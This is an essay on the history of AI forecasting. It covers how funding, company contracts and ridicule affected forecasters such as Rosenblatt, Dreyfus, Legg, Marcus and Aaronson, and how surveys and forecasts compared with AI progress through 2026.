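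The sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved and gave a different account in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991). He identifies three main American groups, two of which had run into a technical problem and quit before the book came out. The simplest network adds up its weighted inputs and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. It can't learn to fire only when exactly one of two inputs is on. The threshold can't be below zero, because the unit must stay off when both inputs are off. If each input alone exceeds the threshold, both together do too, so the unit wrongly fires when both are on. Adding a second layer of units removes this limit, but nobody knew a reliable way to train the extra layer. A review had already used this example in 1961, and Frank Rosenblatt, who invented the network called the perceptron, listed the training problem among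 its open questions in 1962.

Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford worked on multilayer networks and, as he told Olazaran, "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". By the mid-1960s he was having more success applying his learning algorithm to antennas, and other engineers later used it to cancel echoes on telephone lines. The group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of money for neural networks in 1966 and moved to symbolic AI.

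Only Rosenblatt, at Cornell, was still working on perceptrons in 1969, and he was short of money. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research, which funded Rosenblatt, recalled that his office could give $40,000 or $50,000, while the defence research agency ARPA could give millions. Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before *Perceptrons* appeared. One reason, he said, was that Rosenblatt "wasn't offering a large pay-off". If so, the funders wanted a bolder forecast about practical uses than he was willing to make, and weren't punishing him for a wild one.

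A Cornell colleague gave another explanation for Rosenblatt's loss of funding at a tribute in 1971, after Rosenblatt died in a boating accident. The colleague said Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until the Mansfield Amendment required military-funded research to have direct military relevance. That rule applied to basic research of all kinds.

These exits look more like people giving up on a hard problem than people fleeing ridicule. *Perceptrons* mattered more for what happened next. Its proofs covered only single-layer networks. Minsky and Papert offered an "intuitive judgement" that the extension to multilayer networks would be sterile, and they described checking it as an important research problem. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block objected in a 1970 review that they had treated a preliminary step as the finished structure. Most of the field nevertheless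 took the book to show that the whole approach was a dead end. Olazaran's 1996 article attributes this reading to the growing authority of symbolic AI and its control over resources. Symbolic AI already had ARPA's support and the best access to computers at the time.

Neural network researchers didn't have a good way to train multilayer networks, which gave outsiders a reason to doubt them that had nothing to do with power. This weakens Olazaran's argument that the winning side's technical superiority is a result of how a controversy ends and so can't explain the ending. His evidence does show that the field drew a much broader conclusion than the proofs supported.

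Critics and supporters of neural networks both later had reasons to exaggerate the effect of *Perceptrons*. In 1981, while symbolic AI was dominant, Minsky told an interviewer that the book had stopped a flood of papers and that ten years had gone by without another significant one. But Stephen Grossberg, Teuvo Kohonen, Christoph von der Malsburg and others published important work on neural networks in the 1970s. In 1989, with neural networks back in favour, Grossberg recalled Minsky and Papert's "political hostility" to his work when he was a professor at MIT. Papert admits in *One AI or Many?*, an essay on the Daily Papert site, that he is not a neutral observer. Garvey (2018) warns in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* that insiders wrote most histories of AI.

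### The lean years

People who kept working on neural networks in the 1970s mostly did so outside AI. Olazaran finds them in neuroscience and psychology, and relatively more of them in Europe than before, including Geoffrey Hinton in Britain. In Japan, Kunihiko Fukushima and Shun-ichi Amari also continued. The approach probably survived because researchers could pursue it in these fields when AI departments wouldn't support it. Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute who had switched to symbolic AI also faced cuts in the 1970s, to their robot project, Shakey.

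Neural networks became popular again in the 1980s, when researchers popularised back-propagation, a method for training several layers at once. They fell out of fashion in the 1990s, as other learning methods matched or beat them with less effort. This time, AI as a whole was shrinking too. According to Communications of the ACM, attendance at AI conferences did not fully recover until the early 2010s, so a researcher who left the field may have done so for reasons unrelated to neural networks.

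In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which supports small international groups of researchers, started a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. Hinton, by then at the University of Toronto, led it, and its members included Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Yann LeCun in New York, who had earlier built networks that read handwritten cheques. *Wired* magazine put the programme's budget at less than $400,000 a year. In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues published a way to train deep networks, which have many layers, by first training one layer at a time. In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a deep network in ImageNet, a contest to label photographs. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, and most of the field soon changed its mind about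 deep networks.

The dates, publications and contest results are documented, but evidence of the earlier hostility to neural networks comes mostly from the recollections of researchers who later succeeded. Hinton has said that a conference rejected one of his papers because it had already accepted another on deep learning. Members of the Canadian programme recall that the organisers of a leading conference rejected their workshop proposal in 2007, and that they used Canadian money to hold their own session nearby. Bengio has said that he had to press students to work on neural networks because the students worried about finding jobs. In a letter written at the time, in 2012, LeCun protested that a computer vision conference had rejected his group's paper although, he said, its system had set records on standard tests.

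I find these stories believable, but they can't show how large the penalty was. Good papers on fashionable methods get rejected too. A fair comparison would include equally good papers on other methods, as well as the neural network researchers who gave up and never became famous.

The Canadian programme resembles Kitcher's laboratory head, who moves several people at once. It only needed to give a few people in different cities reasons to keep working and talking to each other, not to persuade the field. This fits the argument in Viola's *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (2015) that a good division of effort depends on institutions as well as individual incentives.

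It is less clear how much the lean years delayed progress. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, thought a large machine in the 1960s would have been pointless because adequate hardware did not exist. A reader commenting on *The Perceptron Controversy* argues that working neural networks twenty years earlier would have needed an unaffordable amount of silicon. In 1987 the neural network researcher Terrence Sejnowski estimated that processing power comparable to the brain's would not be available for $3 million until about 2015. If computing power was the main constraint, the field's doubts delayed the revival by less than the length of the lean years suggests. But researchers could have looked for better training methods on small computers, which would have left the field readier when large ones arrived.

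### Patient funding for a failure

Patient funding also keeps unsuccessful approaches going. In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year, $850 million effort to build a new kind of computer for AI. The project emphasised natural language and knowledge processing, and planned to run logical rules on many processors at once. According to Olazaran, it prompted the American and British governments to start their own programmes. One was the US defence research agency's Strategic Computing programme, which Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002) follows to 1993.

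Unlike neural network researchers, the Fifth Generation team had the protection of a long horizon, a common goal and a sponsor that didn't need quick profits. By 1992 it had built working parallel computers, but they had little commercial use because ordinary computers had improved so fast that few people needed specialised ones. The ministry offered the software to anyone for free.

Ignoring inflation and exchange rates, the Fifth Generation's budget would have paid for the Canadian programme for about two thousand years. This comparison favours small grants to unpopular groups, but it leaves out the small programmes that led nowhere. Denicoff told Olazaran that he had often heard scientists who had lost their funding say one more year or one more million dollars would have been enough. A funder in 2004 could not have told from such a plea whether neural networks were more like the perceptron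 of 1966 or the winning network of 2012. Funders can limit the cost of being wrong by keeping such grants small, as the Canadians did, and by asking for results that would change their minds.

### Contracts inside AI companies

Employees of AI companies see systems before the public does, so a penalty that silences them can remove information that nobody else has. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, and those who signed were barred from revealing that the agreements existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher known for his AI forecasts, refused to sign and said the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

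OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the provision. OpenAI then released former employees from the agreements, and Kokotajlo kept his equity. In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms and said it would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns.

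A threat can silence people even if the company never carries it out. Its effects are also unusually hard to see, because a person who has signed can't explain the silence. Such agreements mainly discourage forecasts that would embarrass an employer, such as that its next system will be dangerous or that its progress is about to stall. They don't discourage forecasts that the company will soon build something wonderful, which employees who own shares already have a reason to prefer.

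In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement terms against people who raise concerns about risk. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

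California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, covers part of that gap. It forbids developers of the most powerful models from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The European Union's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

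These laws do little to protect forecasts. The California act covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and it protects what they tell managers or the authorities, not what they tell the public. A safety researcher who reports evidence of a specific danger to the state's attorney general is protected, but an engineer who writes on a blog that AI will probably match human researchers by 2028, and that the company isn't ready, generally has no such protection.

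## Who was mocked for AI forecasts, and for what

Ridicule is less well documented than a contract or a lost grant. The account usually comes from the person who was mocked, often years later and without naming anyone. Comparing people mocked for expecting fast AI progress with people mocked for expecting slow progress requires the same standard of evidence for both groups.

A fully documented case has a dated forecast, a remark by an identifiable person that mocks the forecast without arguing against it, a record of any penalty beyond words (such as a lost job), and the outcome as of December 2026. Very few of the familiar stories have all four. Some of the forecasts have no date, some of the mockers have no names, and some remarks that sound like mockery came with serious arguments.

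The standard also excludes ridicule for anything other than a forecast. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematics papers produced by an AI model. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson 2026) recounts that a group called the Association for Human Mathematics objected that mathematicians hadn't asked for this work, and that the objection was widely mocked on social media. Aaronson joined in, imagining the mathematician G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had wanted all those bizarre identities. This case is excluded because the group was complaining about OpenAI's conduct and had made no prediction.

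### People who expected fast progress

Ray Kurzweil predicted in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that it would convince human judges in conversation that it was a person. This is his best-known forecast, and he has not changed the date. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, told American Scientist in 2007 that the books of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec were like very good food blended with dog excrement. He added that they were smart people whose sound ideas were hard to separate from the rubbish. In 2010 the biologist PZ Myers compared Kurzweil to the New Age author Deepak Chopra, after press reports that Kurzweil expected scientists to reverse-engineer the brain within a decade. Kurzweil replied that he had said two decades.

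Neither remark seems to have harmed Kurzweil, and Google hired him as a director of engineering in 2012. The deadline for his forecast is still three years away. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported that judges in five-minute chats picked the language model GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil's public bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor requires a much harder test, with interviews lasting hours. Hofstadter's views have moved much closer to Kurzweil's, and he said in 2023 that recent AI had shaken his core beliefs and frightened him.

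Shane Legg's forecast was more precise. In 2011 he gave a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. At the end of that year he said he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, a system with basic sight, hearing, movement and language, with nearly all of these abilities learned.

The evidence that people mocked Legg comes mostly from Legg. He told MIT Technology Review in 2020 that talking about AGI in the early 2000s put you on the "lunatic fringe", and that there was an astonishing amount of eye-rolling at conferences even in 2010. TIME's report that Hinton and Bengio thought he was crazy also rests on his account. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher who co-organised a workshop on human-level AI in the mid-2000s, recalls in *Artificial General Intelligence* that AGI was a controversial topic at the time, which gives Legg's account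 some independent support. But a topic can be controversial without being ridiculed, and nobody seems to have joked in writing about Legg's predicted dates when he published them.

Legg is now chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind, so any loss was temporary. According to TIME, he would often tell job applicants how soon AGI might arrive and how dangerous it could be, to see how they responded. The closest match to the proto-AGI he forecast is probably Gato, which DeepMind released in 2022, about three years after his deadline. Gato was a single network that could play video games, caption images, chat and control a robot arm, but it didn't process sound. His forecast of even odds of AGI by 2028 is still open.

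Aaronson's story about GPT-3 has a clearer remark but a vaguer forecast, since he expected a revolution in generative AI without naming a year. Besides calling GPT-3 a stochastic parrot, his critics told him, as Aaronson recalls, that it was no different from ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that mostly turned users' statements back into questions. They also told him that nothing of interest had changed. Some of them wrote this in the comments on his own blog, but he doesn't name them. He kept his university post and gained one at OpenAI. It's hard to imagine anyone now defending the comparison with ELIZA, and the 372 papers include a way to compute the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, slightly faster than the method everyone uses. (Aaronson doesn't expect anybody to use the new one in practice.)

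*AI 2027*, the scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, has unusually exact dates, with AI that outperforms the best human programmers in March 2027 and superintelligence that December. The best-known responses to it were criticism rather than mockery. Ali Farhadi, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told The New York Times that it didn't seem to be grounded in scientific evidence, and a blogger called titotal criticized its forecasting model at length. Both responses were harsh, but they gave the forecasters something to check. Many people must also have laughed at the scenario without leaving a remark worth citing. Kokotajlo had already risked his OpenAI equity, but that was over a contract rather than these dates.

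The scenario has done well so far, with events moving at 70–90% of its pace, according to Todd. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion. If the same pace held, superintelligence would arrive between spring 2028 and early 2029 rather than in December 2027. The scenario described what its creators thought was the single most likely course of events, and they gave later dates for even odds of superintelligence. Mocking them on 1 January 2028 for missing a deadline would therefore somewhat misrepresent their forecast.

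### "Pure fantasy"

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, made the forecast that is easiest to check. On a podcast in July 2025, which The Singju Post (2025) transcribed, he said that AI-based "world class mathematicians" were likely to emerge within a year, and world-class AI programmers within one or two. He reasoned that mathematics and programming use much simpler languages than people do, and that an AI can practise them endlessly with only electricity because it needs no real-world data.

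Todd quotes Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University and the best-known critic of today's AI methods, as calling the forecast "pure fantasy". Todd gives only those two words, so it is unclear whether Marcus was simply mocking the forecast or went on to explain his criticism. Some mathematicians were amused too. *more thoughts on benchmarks*, a post on the mathematics blog Silicon Reckoner, reported no robot sightings during four days at a conference in Colorado, and added that such a gathering would be impossible by 2035 if you believed what Schmidt calls the "San Francisco consensus". Schmidt lost nothing, and he was not generally an excitable forecaster. On the same podcast he said that other people's dates for superintelligence were probably too early by a factor of one and a half to two. A month later he co-wrote an op-ed that called the timing of AGI uncertain, which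 Lichtenberg (2025) discusses in *‘It’s almost tragic’*.

Schmidt's year ended on 17 July 2026. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* lists AI results from around that date. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Noga Alon called it arguably the best-known problem in its subfield. On 19 July, Levent Alpöge announced that Claude had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 question about equations. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports that others had verified it by the next morning. By early August, OpenAI had announced solutions to ten more major open problems.

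One famous result by the deadline may not make a world-class mathematician, but the results of the next few months left little room for doubt. In September an OpenAI model solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Aaronson puts the computing cost at $15 million or more and the proof at 166 pages, and notes that it allowed an external force on the fluid. On 20 November Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result on the same problem, and Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same day. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Independent mathematicians ran several checkers on it and found every step valid. Just before the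 announcement, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the forecasting site Metaculus put a proof at around 2035, so Schmidt had been well ahead of hobbyist forecasters.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but argues that it shows little about AGI, because a brilliant mathematician guided the process for months and the system relied on Lean and a library of over two million lines of mathematics that people had written for it. Few other fields have anything like that. He compares the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, which impressed people but didn't generalise. He also notes that in 2024 he predicted that methods with checkable answers would help mathematics more than other fields.

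That is close to the reason Schmidt gave for expecting the breakthrough. Both men thought mathematics was special because an AI can work on it without the messy outside world, and they seem to have differed mainly over how soon that would matter. Discussing this in July 2025 might have helped them both. The disagreement now is about what comes next. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including building better AI. Alpöge also gives the human less credit than Marcus does, writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

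### People who expected slow progress

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus taught at MIT, a centre of AI research, when the RAND Corporation issued his *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* in 1965. He argued that early successes with simple problems had misled AI researchers, as success in distilling mercury had once misled alchemists into thinking they would soon make gold. He thought further progress would need a different kind of computer, more like the brain. He gave no date, but he was responding to people who had, including Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI. In 1958 they had predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem.

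The responses are unusually well documented because the historians Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier later interviewed the people involved. Simon told McCorduck that he resented seeing RAND's name on "that garbage". Seymour Papert's long rebuttal, subtitled *A Budget of Fallacies*, contains real arguments as well as scorn. Dreyfus had made fun of a chess program that lost to a ten-year-old, so Papert arranged for him to play a newer one written at MIT, and Dreyfus lost. A computing newsletter ran a headline joking that a ten-year-old could beat the machine but the machine could beat Dreyfus.

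Dreyfus was also shunned. He recalled that colleagues who worked on AI "dared not be seen having lunch with me". Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA and disagreed with Dreyfus, confirmed this and said he made a point of eating with him in public because shunning him was no way to treat a human being. Because an opponent confirmed it, this is the best-attested case of social punishment for an AI forecast. It doesn't appear to have ended Dreyfus's career. He moved to the University of California, Berkeley, in 1968 and stayed there. He expanded the paper into a book, *What Computers Can't Do*, and MIT's own press published a new edition in 1992.

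Simon and Newell's ten years passed without a computer chess champion, and Deep Blue took another three decades. An automated prover settled an open question in algebra in 1996, but machines did not settle famous problems until 2026. Dreyfus was therefore right about the 1960s and its methods. He was wrong that progress needed a new kind of computer, since today's systems run on digital ones, although they learn from examples, as brains do, instead of following rules written by programmers. Dreyfus had compared his colleagues to alchemists, and Simon told him that people he had bitten were likely to bite back. Crevier judged that time had proved some of Dreyfus's comments right, and that the field might have acted on them sooner if he had made them less aggressively.

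Half a century later, in March 2022, Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine Nautilus. That spring, as OpenAI was presenting a new system that drew pictures from written descriptions, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wished on Twitter for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic". Altman named nobody, but Marcus took the remark to be about him, and the timing makes that plausible. In June, Marcus wrote in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think* that general-purpose, human-level AI (AGI) was still "light-years away". Around then he offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that there would be no AGI by the end of 2029.

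OpenAI had no say over Marcus's job, but it did control his access to GPT-3. In 2020 he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote in MIT Technology Review that the company had repeatedly put off their requests for access while giving it to journalists. They had to ask a colleague with access to run their tests. This was two years before Altman's remark, so it can't have resulted from the same quarrel, and OpenAI may have had other reasons for the delay. Still, a company can make a sceptic's forecasts less informed by restricting access to its systems, even if it never mocks him.

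Marcus's public standing grew. In May 2023 he testified to a US Senate committee alongside Altman. In August 2025, after OpenAI's disappointing launch of GPT-5, the headline of Lichtenberg's article described the AI backlash as "validating" what Marcus had been saying for years. That verdict looked much weaker within twelve months. The wall he described in 2022 didn't stop progress, but the bet he offered would still be open. One of its five tests was whether AI could turn ordinary published proofs into a form that a computer can check, and the Riemann proof suggests that AI will pass at least this test before 2029. Marcus was more careful about OpenAI's October release. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) says the new system might be a legitimate step toward AGI or might have no generality at all, and complains that OpenAI had revealed too little for anyone to tell.

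Aaronson was also mocked for saying that human-level AI might be thousands of years away. He said it in a 2009 online conversation with Yudkowsky, though he added that he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI. When Yudkowsky was incredulous, Aaronson repeated the remark. In December 2023, people who feared that AI would destroy humanity dug up the recording and ridiculed him on Twitter. Aaronson again doesn't name them, and the only penalty he reports is that the ridicule stung. He agrees that he was wrong and says he goes over the mistake every day.

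But the mockery simplified what he had said. He described his uncertainty as being "in the exponent", meaning he was unsure even how many digits the number of years would have. For illustration, suppose he thought the wait equally likely to be 10 to 100 years, 100 to 1,000, or 1,000 to 10,000, with the chance spread in the same way inside each range. On that view, a wait of thousands of years would be quite plausible, but there would also be a one in three chance of human-level AI within a century and about an 8% chance by the end of 2026. That would be a poor forecast in hindsight but not an absurd one. By contrast, two years later Legg gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028.

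Aaronson defended his younger self by arguing that Yudkowsky hadn't foreseen the route to advanced AI either. Yudkowsky seems to have expected someone to discover a revolutionary key to AI, but making neural networks bigger is what worked. One commenter told Aaronson that he had been wrong for the right reasons and Yudkowsky right for the wrong ones. By September 2026 Aaronson was less inclined to divide the credit between them, and wrote that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes.

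Some sceptics under the same 2023 post admitted their mistakes or set themselves a test unprompted. Davis, Marcus's collaborator, wrote that he hadn't foreseen the boom in 2010, in 2016 or even in 2019, and called his record on all kinds of predictions "dismal". The physicist Mark Srednicki maintained that even human-level AI was nowhere close and added that ChatGPT hadn't learned to multiply. He said he would be impressed by an AI that could find the "elementary" proof of the prime number theorem, a result about how common primes are, given only the elementary facts it needs. Less than three years later, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a far deeper statement about primes, but it had every available tool, so it didn't quite meet his conditions.

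In *The AI Timelines Scam*, a July 2019 essay on the forum LessWrong, Jessica Taylor used the cases of Dreyfus and Marcus to argue that AI organisations gain money and attention from the belief that AGI is near, and that the field protects this belief by discrediting people who question it. Taylor was a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Her modern example was a 2018 Twitter exchange about the limits of deep learning, in which Yann LeCun told Marcus that LeCun and others had long been saying the same thing but were trying to do something about it. Taylor objected that if only people with a solution may criticise, every acceptable critic must also offer a new reason to think AI is close.

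This is a good argument about how a norm could silence pessimists, but it isn't evidence of ridicule, because LeCun gave reasons. Taylor's own title was at least as hostile as anything LeCun wrote. Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected in the comments that "scam" was the wrong word for honest but biased reasoning. The essay gave no date of its own for AGI, and it attacked an organisation that thought AGI would probably come within 20 years, a forecast that can't be scored until 2039. Any later sceptic who relied on the essay to dismiss forecasts of fast progress would have been badly surprised by 2026.

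### Power, community and audience

Most of the mockers in these cases couldn't do much to the people they mocked.

| Forecaster | Who mocked | Relation to the forecaster | Recorded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Hofstadter, Myers | Scholars in other fields | None |
| Legg | Researchers, mostly unnamed | His own field, able to judge his work | None lasting |
| Aaronson, on GPT-3 | Unnamed critics | Partly readers of his blog | None |
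| *AI 2027* | Nobody clearly on record | Critics inside and outside the field | None |
| Schmidt | Marcus | Critic with no hold over him | None |
| Dreyfus | Simon, Papert, MIT researchers | Same university, richer and more powerful field | Ostracism |
| Marcus | Altman | Head of a company whose systems he studied | Delayed access to GPT-3, two years earlier |
| Aaronson, on 2009 | Unnamed people worried about AI | A community in which he had friends | None |
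| Taylor | Nobody clearly on record | Fellow forum members, who argued | None |

The people mocked for forecasting slow progress were treated worse, but two cases are too few to show that the field is harsher to pessimists. In both cases, the mockers had resources that the forecaster lacked. AI researchers at MIT in the 1960s had generous military funding and a reason to protect it, and OpenAI in 2022 had the most talked-about systems in the world. When Legg was looking for sympathetic colleagues around 2005, academics who thought human-level AI was too remote to discuss had the advantage, and he remembers eye-rolling at optimists instead. These cases suggest that ridicule hurts when it comes from whoever controls the money, the jobs or the machines at the time, whether they expect fast or slow progress.

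Several of these forecasts weren't contrarian in the forecaster's own community. Schmidt presented his view of mathematics as the common opinion in San Francisco. Marcus, who mocked him, was from a rival camp, and people rarely lose friends on their own side when the other side mocks them. Legg, Dreyfus and Aaronson (in 2023) were mocked by people closer to them. Dreyfus wasn't an AI researcher, but he shared a cafeteria with the researchers who mocked him.

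As far as the record shows, nobody on either list lost a post or a grant because of a forecast, but such losses may not be rare. Ridicule makes the news when the target is well known, and well-known people are the hardest to fire. The inexperienced stock analysts who lost jobs over bold forecasts weren't famous, and neither were the students who told Bengio they worried about finding work if they studied neural networks. A doctoral student who thinks a forecast will hurt her job prospects probably won't make it publicly.

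For some forecasters, ridicule works more as publicity than as a penalty. Kurzweil's books sold well, Dreyfus's stayed in print for decades, and a jibe from Altman is a useful credential for someone who writes a newsletter about AI's failings. People who depend on an audience have the motive that Ottaviani and Sørensen described in contests, which reward forecasters for standing apart from the crowd. If ridicule deters academics but promotes commentators, the public will increasingly hear contrarian forecasts from people with a reason to exaggerate. Careful dissenters would be missing, and listeners would have some reason to think dissenters are cranks.

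People also switch between being mocked and mocking others. Marcus was a target in 2022 and called Schmidt's forecast a fantasy in 2025. Aaronson, who had written with feeling about ridicule from both directions, wrote in September 2026 that one must be "a particular kind of idiot" to deny what AI was doing. He was talking about present facts more than forecasts, and he had stronger grounds than the people who laughed at GPT-3. But a sceptic with a sound argument about, for example, the next ten years of medicine could easily feel included in the insult.

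### The cases nobody retells

Nearly everyone on these lists is famous, unlike most people who were mocked for a forecast and then proved wrong. Suppose that people have mocked 1,000 AI forecasters and that 50 of them turned out to be right. If people still tell the stories of half of those 50 but only 2% of the rest, they will tell 25 stories of vindication and 19 of failure. A reader of these stories would conclude that mocked forecasters are right 57% of the time, when the true figure is 5%. These numbers are invented, but almost any plausible ones would give a bias in the same direction. Nobody knows how large that bias is for AI.

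Who looks right also depends on when the list is drawn up. In 1975, Dreyfus would have looked right, and Simon and Newell wrong. In August 2025, Marcus could look good, as Lichtenberg's headline shows. In December 2026, after a year of AI advances in mathematics, the people who predicted fast progress look far better, and old remarks are being dug up to fit that view. Todd's example of Marcus on Schmidt is one of these. Sceptics who were just as wrong but polite left no remarks as quotable.

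Lists of mocked forecasts also leave out the forecasts that people never made. Aaronson writes that in 2014 he thought someone should by then be able to build a far better chatbot by training it on all the text on the internet. He wondered why the experts weren't trying it, and assumed they had a good reason he didn't know about. This was roughly the idea behind GPT-3, which came out six years later. Nobody mocked him for it because he deferred to the experts instead of making the forecast.

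## How the AI forecasts turned out

Surveys and tournaments avoid the selection problem of famous stories because they record everyone's forecasts before the outcomes are known. They also allow comparisons between groups that face different penalties. A superforecaster, an AI professor and the head of an AI company don't risk the same embarrassment by predicting fast progress. If embarrassment distorts forecasts, these groups' errors should differ accordingly.

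### The last eighteen months

Todd reviewed forecasts made since early 2025 against events up to October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Anyone who expected company leaders' six-month promises to take six to eighteen months would have done fairly well.

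Several of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. Todd joined the panel in August 2025.

| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd, above most of the panel: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
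| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems | Todd, above most of the panel: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task, in hours of expert work, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026, by Todd's count |
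| Effect on economic output and employment | Most forecasters: nothing large yet | Nothing large yet |

The errors shrink from the top of the table to the bottom. Forecasters badly underestimated what AI could do on tests, underestimated its sales by less, and were right that it would not have transformed the economy by now. Someone in early 2025 who expected slow progress could therefore have been very wrong about AI's mathematical ability but quite right about its effect on jobs.

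The forecasts were most wrong about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an unsolved problem, such as one of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. An OpenAI model solved a version of one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, less than two years after the survey. Todd, who expected original insight to lag further behind success on problems with known answers than it did, gave AI a 7% chance of doing it by December 2027.

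Other forecasters also underestimated how fast AI would progress. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), LEAP's founding report, experts gave AI a 60% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. They also expected much less from AI than the heads of the leading laboratories did.

Although the company leaders did well, Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), an anonymous and hostile scorecard, lists two clear misses: Elon Musk's forecast of AGI by the end of 2025, and a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would write 90% of code within six months. It adds that Musk has predicted AGI "within the next year" for several years running. Someone who keeps making that forecast will eventually be right, and people will remember the year it came true. "Slightly too fast" fairly describes the group's shorter-range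 promises, but not Musk's repeated AGI forecasts.

### Surveys of researchers over a longer period

AI researchers have sometimes overestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander graded two surveys that asked researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school essay. Of the milestones that had come due by 2023, the 352 researchers who answered in 2016 predicted six too early and six too late. They correctly predicted the year for the essay.

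The second survey, in summer 2022, used the same questions, but its forecasts were far less accurate. By the time Alexander wrote, nine milestones had happened, all earlier than the respondents expected, and eight fell outside their 90% ranges. Some had already happened when the researchers answered. AI beat champion poker players in 2019, for example, but the researchers expected that in 2027. ChatGPT reached five more milestones about three months after the survey closed, and they had expected those to take four to ten years.

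Alexander noticed that the researchers' predicted dates had moved later by a median of three years between the surveys. The dates should not have moved if the researchers had learned nothing new, and should have moved six years if they always said "about eight years from now". In both surveys, experts seem to have given easy-sounding tasks a few years and hard-sounding ones several decades. That worked in 2016, but by 2022 the tasks in between were only months away.

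Forecast dates for human-level AI have since moved earlier. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that the median year in which researchers expect machines to outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between two surveys a year apart. If a group uses its evidence well, the direction of its next revision should be unpredictable, though a surprise like ChatGPT can still cause a large one. In recent years, anyone who guessed that the next revision would be toward an earlier date would mostly have been right.

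### When forecasts were too fast

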